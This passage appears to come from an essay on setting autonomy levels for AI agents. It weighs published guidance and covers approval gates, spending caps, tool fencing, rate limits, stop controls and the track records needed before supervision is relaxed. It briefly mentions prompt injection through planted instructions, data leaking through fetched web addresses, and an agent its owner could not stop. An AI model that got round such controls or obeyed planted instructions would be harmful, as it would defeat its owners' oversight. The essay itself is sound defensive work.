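Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that works out which department should deal with each incoming document and emails it there. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but left this out once the classification was accurate enough. An expert sees only the documents classified with low confidence. Safin and Balta count the emails as reversible because the person who receives a misdirected document can correct the error. That is reasonable for routine documents sent to colleagues, but not for a medical file that the wrong department should never see. They also don't report the system's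 accuracy, so others can't judge whether the designers dropped the approval step too early.

An agent that reorders office supplies has standing authority to spend money, but its owner can keep the amount small. If the agent may spend only $200 a month, with three named suppliers, it can lose at most $200 a month. The limit has to cover total spending as well as each order. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a limit only on each order, so its forty orders could have committed 2 million rupees.

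### Who would allow more, and who less

Yoon, writing for the software company PostHog, would allow more autonomy in software development. Yoon recommends "self-driving mode" for work that is easy to check and undo, without requiring isolation. Yoon would also delegate work that is easy to check but hard to undo. PostHog's own agent for approving code changes still passes sensitive changes to a person.

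The right level of autonomy depends on the model as well as the task, although Yoon argues that it depends only on the task. Without backups, cutting the model's error rate from 2% to 0.5% would raise the value of the unsupervised records task from −$20 to $55. With backups, the same improvement would add only $7.50. The task therefore matters most once the owner has limited the harm, but where the harm is still large, the model's error rate can determine whether delegation is worthwhile.

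*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes an even more ambitious arrangement, in which a manager agent delegates to other agents, checks their work and consults a person only on decisions that need one. Some engineers may already run hundreds or thousands of agents this way. Osmani still asks what verification would justify a given level of autonomy. Good tests may be enough for code, but few tests exist for a promise to a client.

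Government security agencies would allow less. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) describes agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. The Australian agency wrote this guidance with international partners and, in announcing it, told organisations to limit agents to low-risk work. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance calls for human approval wherever "the cost of error is high", such as for system resets and the deletion of critical records. The guidance would probably exclude some reversible work on important shared systems. That caution makes sense for readers who run critical infrastructure, but a small business could be less strict about a folder of receipts.

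Mitchell and colleagues would also allow less autonomy, although their definition of full autonomy may not cover an agent confined to an isolated copy. Feng and colleagues make an exception for closed environments, so they could probably accept A4 for isolated work.

A spring 2026 article on Mondaq is more permissive about mailboxes but stricter about the most consequential work. It treats personal agents as fairly benign because their mistakes can usually be remedied, even if only by "an embarrassing manual apology". But an apology won't retrieve a confidential attachment. For complex agents that orchestrate payments or control physical equipment, the article argues that people can't follow events quickly enough to supervise. It advises most companies to wait for automated monitoring, which it then considered at least a year away. If that is right, adding an approval prompt would not make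 such agents safe, and they would be better limited to an advisory role.

### What each level needs

An agent that only gives advice should still be limited to reading the data its task requires, because it may also read instructions that an attacker has planted. The owner should also check that the agent has no way to act. A tool for fetching web pages, for example, can leak data through the addresses it requests.

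At A3, the agent acts, so the harness or the tools have to enforce its limits. Safin and Balta describe "tool fencing", in which a tool rejects any request outside its permitted range, whatever the model has written. For example, a mail tool could send only to addresses already in the client list. Safin and Balta argue that such limits may justify giving an agent more autonomy because they reduce the damage it can do.

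*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out an order for deciding which actions need approval. The harness first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person. For the mailbox, the forbidden list might include changing the password, and the safe list might include moving messages between folders. Replies and deletions would go to the owner, as would any action nobody had thought of, so a gap in the lists causes a delay instead of harm.

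*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule for stopping that combines three conditions. The agent should hand over to a person if

*p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds *B*,

where *p* is the estimated chance of success, *τ* the lowest acceptable chance and *B* the spending limit. The first condition depends on self-monitoring, which is unreliable, but the harness can check the other two with fixed rules. Because any one condition is enough, an overconfident agent still has to stop before an irreversible or expensive action.

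The reviewer also needs enough time. The clerk in the earlier example had one hour to approve 300 replies. If a proper check takes three minutes, the clerk can check 20, and the other 280 should stay as drafts. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews can get worse when approval requests are too frequent or too rushed, so asking the clerk to work faster is not a solution.

The owner has to be able to undo the agent's changes in practice. Safin and Balta propose that the agent write to a pending record first. Where it can't, the owner should test a backup by restoring it before relying on it, since an untested backup may be incomplete. The harness should keep logs where the agent can't edit them, so that the owner can find out which records to restore.

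A stop control needs testing too, preferably from wherever the owner will be when the agent is running. Summer Yue could not stop her agent from her phone. A rate limit gives the owner more time to react. If the harness allows ten deletions a minute and the owner takes five minutes to notice and stop the agent, it can delete at most 50 messages, all of which should still be in the trash folder.

At A4, nobody watches the individual steps, so preparation matters more. Before the agent starts, the owner should approve the plan, cap total spending and running time, and provide tests that the agent can't change. The isolated copy should hold no passwords for live systems. A person should check the finished work before it leaves the copy.

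These supports would not be enough for A5, because a standing policy must cover situations nobody has foreseen, and those are where current agents are least reliable. Darapaneni and colleagues also point out that intent can get lost as agents delegate to other agents. Assuming a 3% loss at each handover, five handovers would lose about 14% of the original intent. Because these losses can accumulate, an agent should never pass on more authority than it has.

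### What would justify raising a level

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents show they are reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". In Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue*, Kate Jones, who heads a forum of UK regulators, similarly compares a new agent to an apprentice whose work you check completely. It is difficult to decide how long to keep checking all of an agent's work.

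If *n* comparable runs produce no harmful error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for the 300 supervised deletions. For the records task without backups, a review that catches 60% of errors is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.67%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 450 clean runs. Backups cut the harm from an error to a tenth, which raises the threshold to about 6.7% and reduces the number of clean runs needed to about 45.

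These numbers assume that someone would have noticed every error. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 3/(*nd*). After 300 apparently clean runs, that bound is about 1.7% if reviewers catch 60% of errors and about 7.4% if they catch 13.6%. An owner who wants to rely on a record should check those runs more carefully than usual, or plant known errors to measure how many the reviewers miss.

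The owner must also count all comparable runs, not just the latest streak. Anyone who restarts the count after each error will eventually see 300 clean runs, even from an agent that fails 1% of the time. A record with one harmful error is still useful, but the error raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the owner would need about 710 runs instead of 450.

"Comparable" is the hardest condition to meet. Yue's weeks of success on a small inbox did not carry over to her real one, probably because the small one never triggered compaction. A record can also contain plenty of newsletters but too few of the messages that matter most. If only 3 of 300 messages came from lawyers and the agent handled all three correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for lawyers' messages is still about 63%.

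A better trial would use the whole inbox and run long enough for the agent's context to be compacted several times. The agent would only propose deletions and replies, so it could make mistakes without deleting or sending anything. The owner could add some difficult cases, such as a contract that looks like an advertisement or an email containing planted instructions.

A clean record also contains no failures, so it can't show whether anyone would detect or recover from one. Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation", which means widening what an agent may do only when there is evidence of clear limits on its authority, failure detection, safe recovery and effective human control. An owner can get some of this evidence by corrupting a few test records, seeing how long it takes anyone to notice, and then restoring them. The security guidance from Australia and its partners also ties greater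 autonomy to better controls, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

The owner should decide what record the agent needs before the trial begins. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) makes this point about the decision to use an agent at all, since without a threshold fixed in advance, no result could show that the decision was wrong. The same applies to raising the agent's level of autonomy, because an owner who is tired of approving things can always find a reason to call the record good enough. Even if the record is very good, the owner can't remove a check that the law requires.

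A higher level of autonomy should also be easy to withdraw. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* recommends giving every level an expiry date, after which the agent needs approval again until someone renews its permission. It also suggests reconsidering the level after a set trigger, such as people having to undo two of the agent's actions in a quarter.

A change of model should prompt a new review too. The owner can have the new model propose, but not carry out, actions for the saved cases, and compare them with the actions people approved before. This is much quicker than building a record from nothing, but it is only a first check, because the new model may fail on cases the old one handled without trouble.
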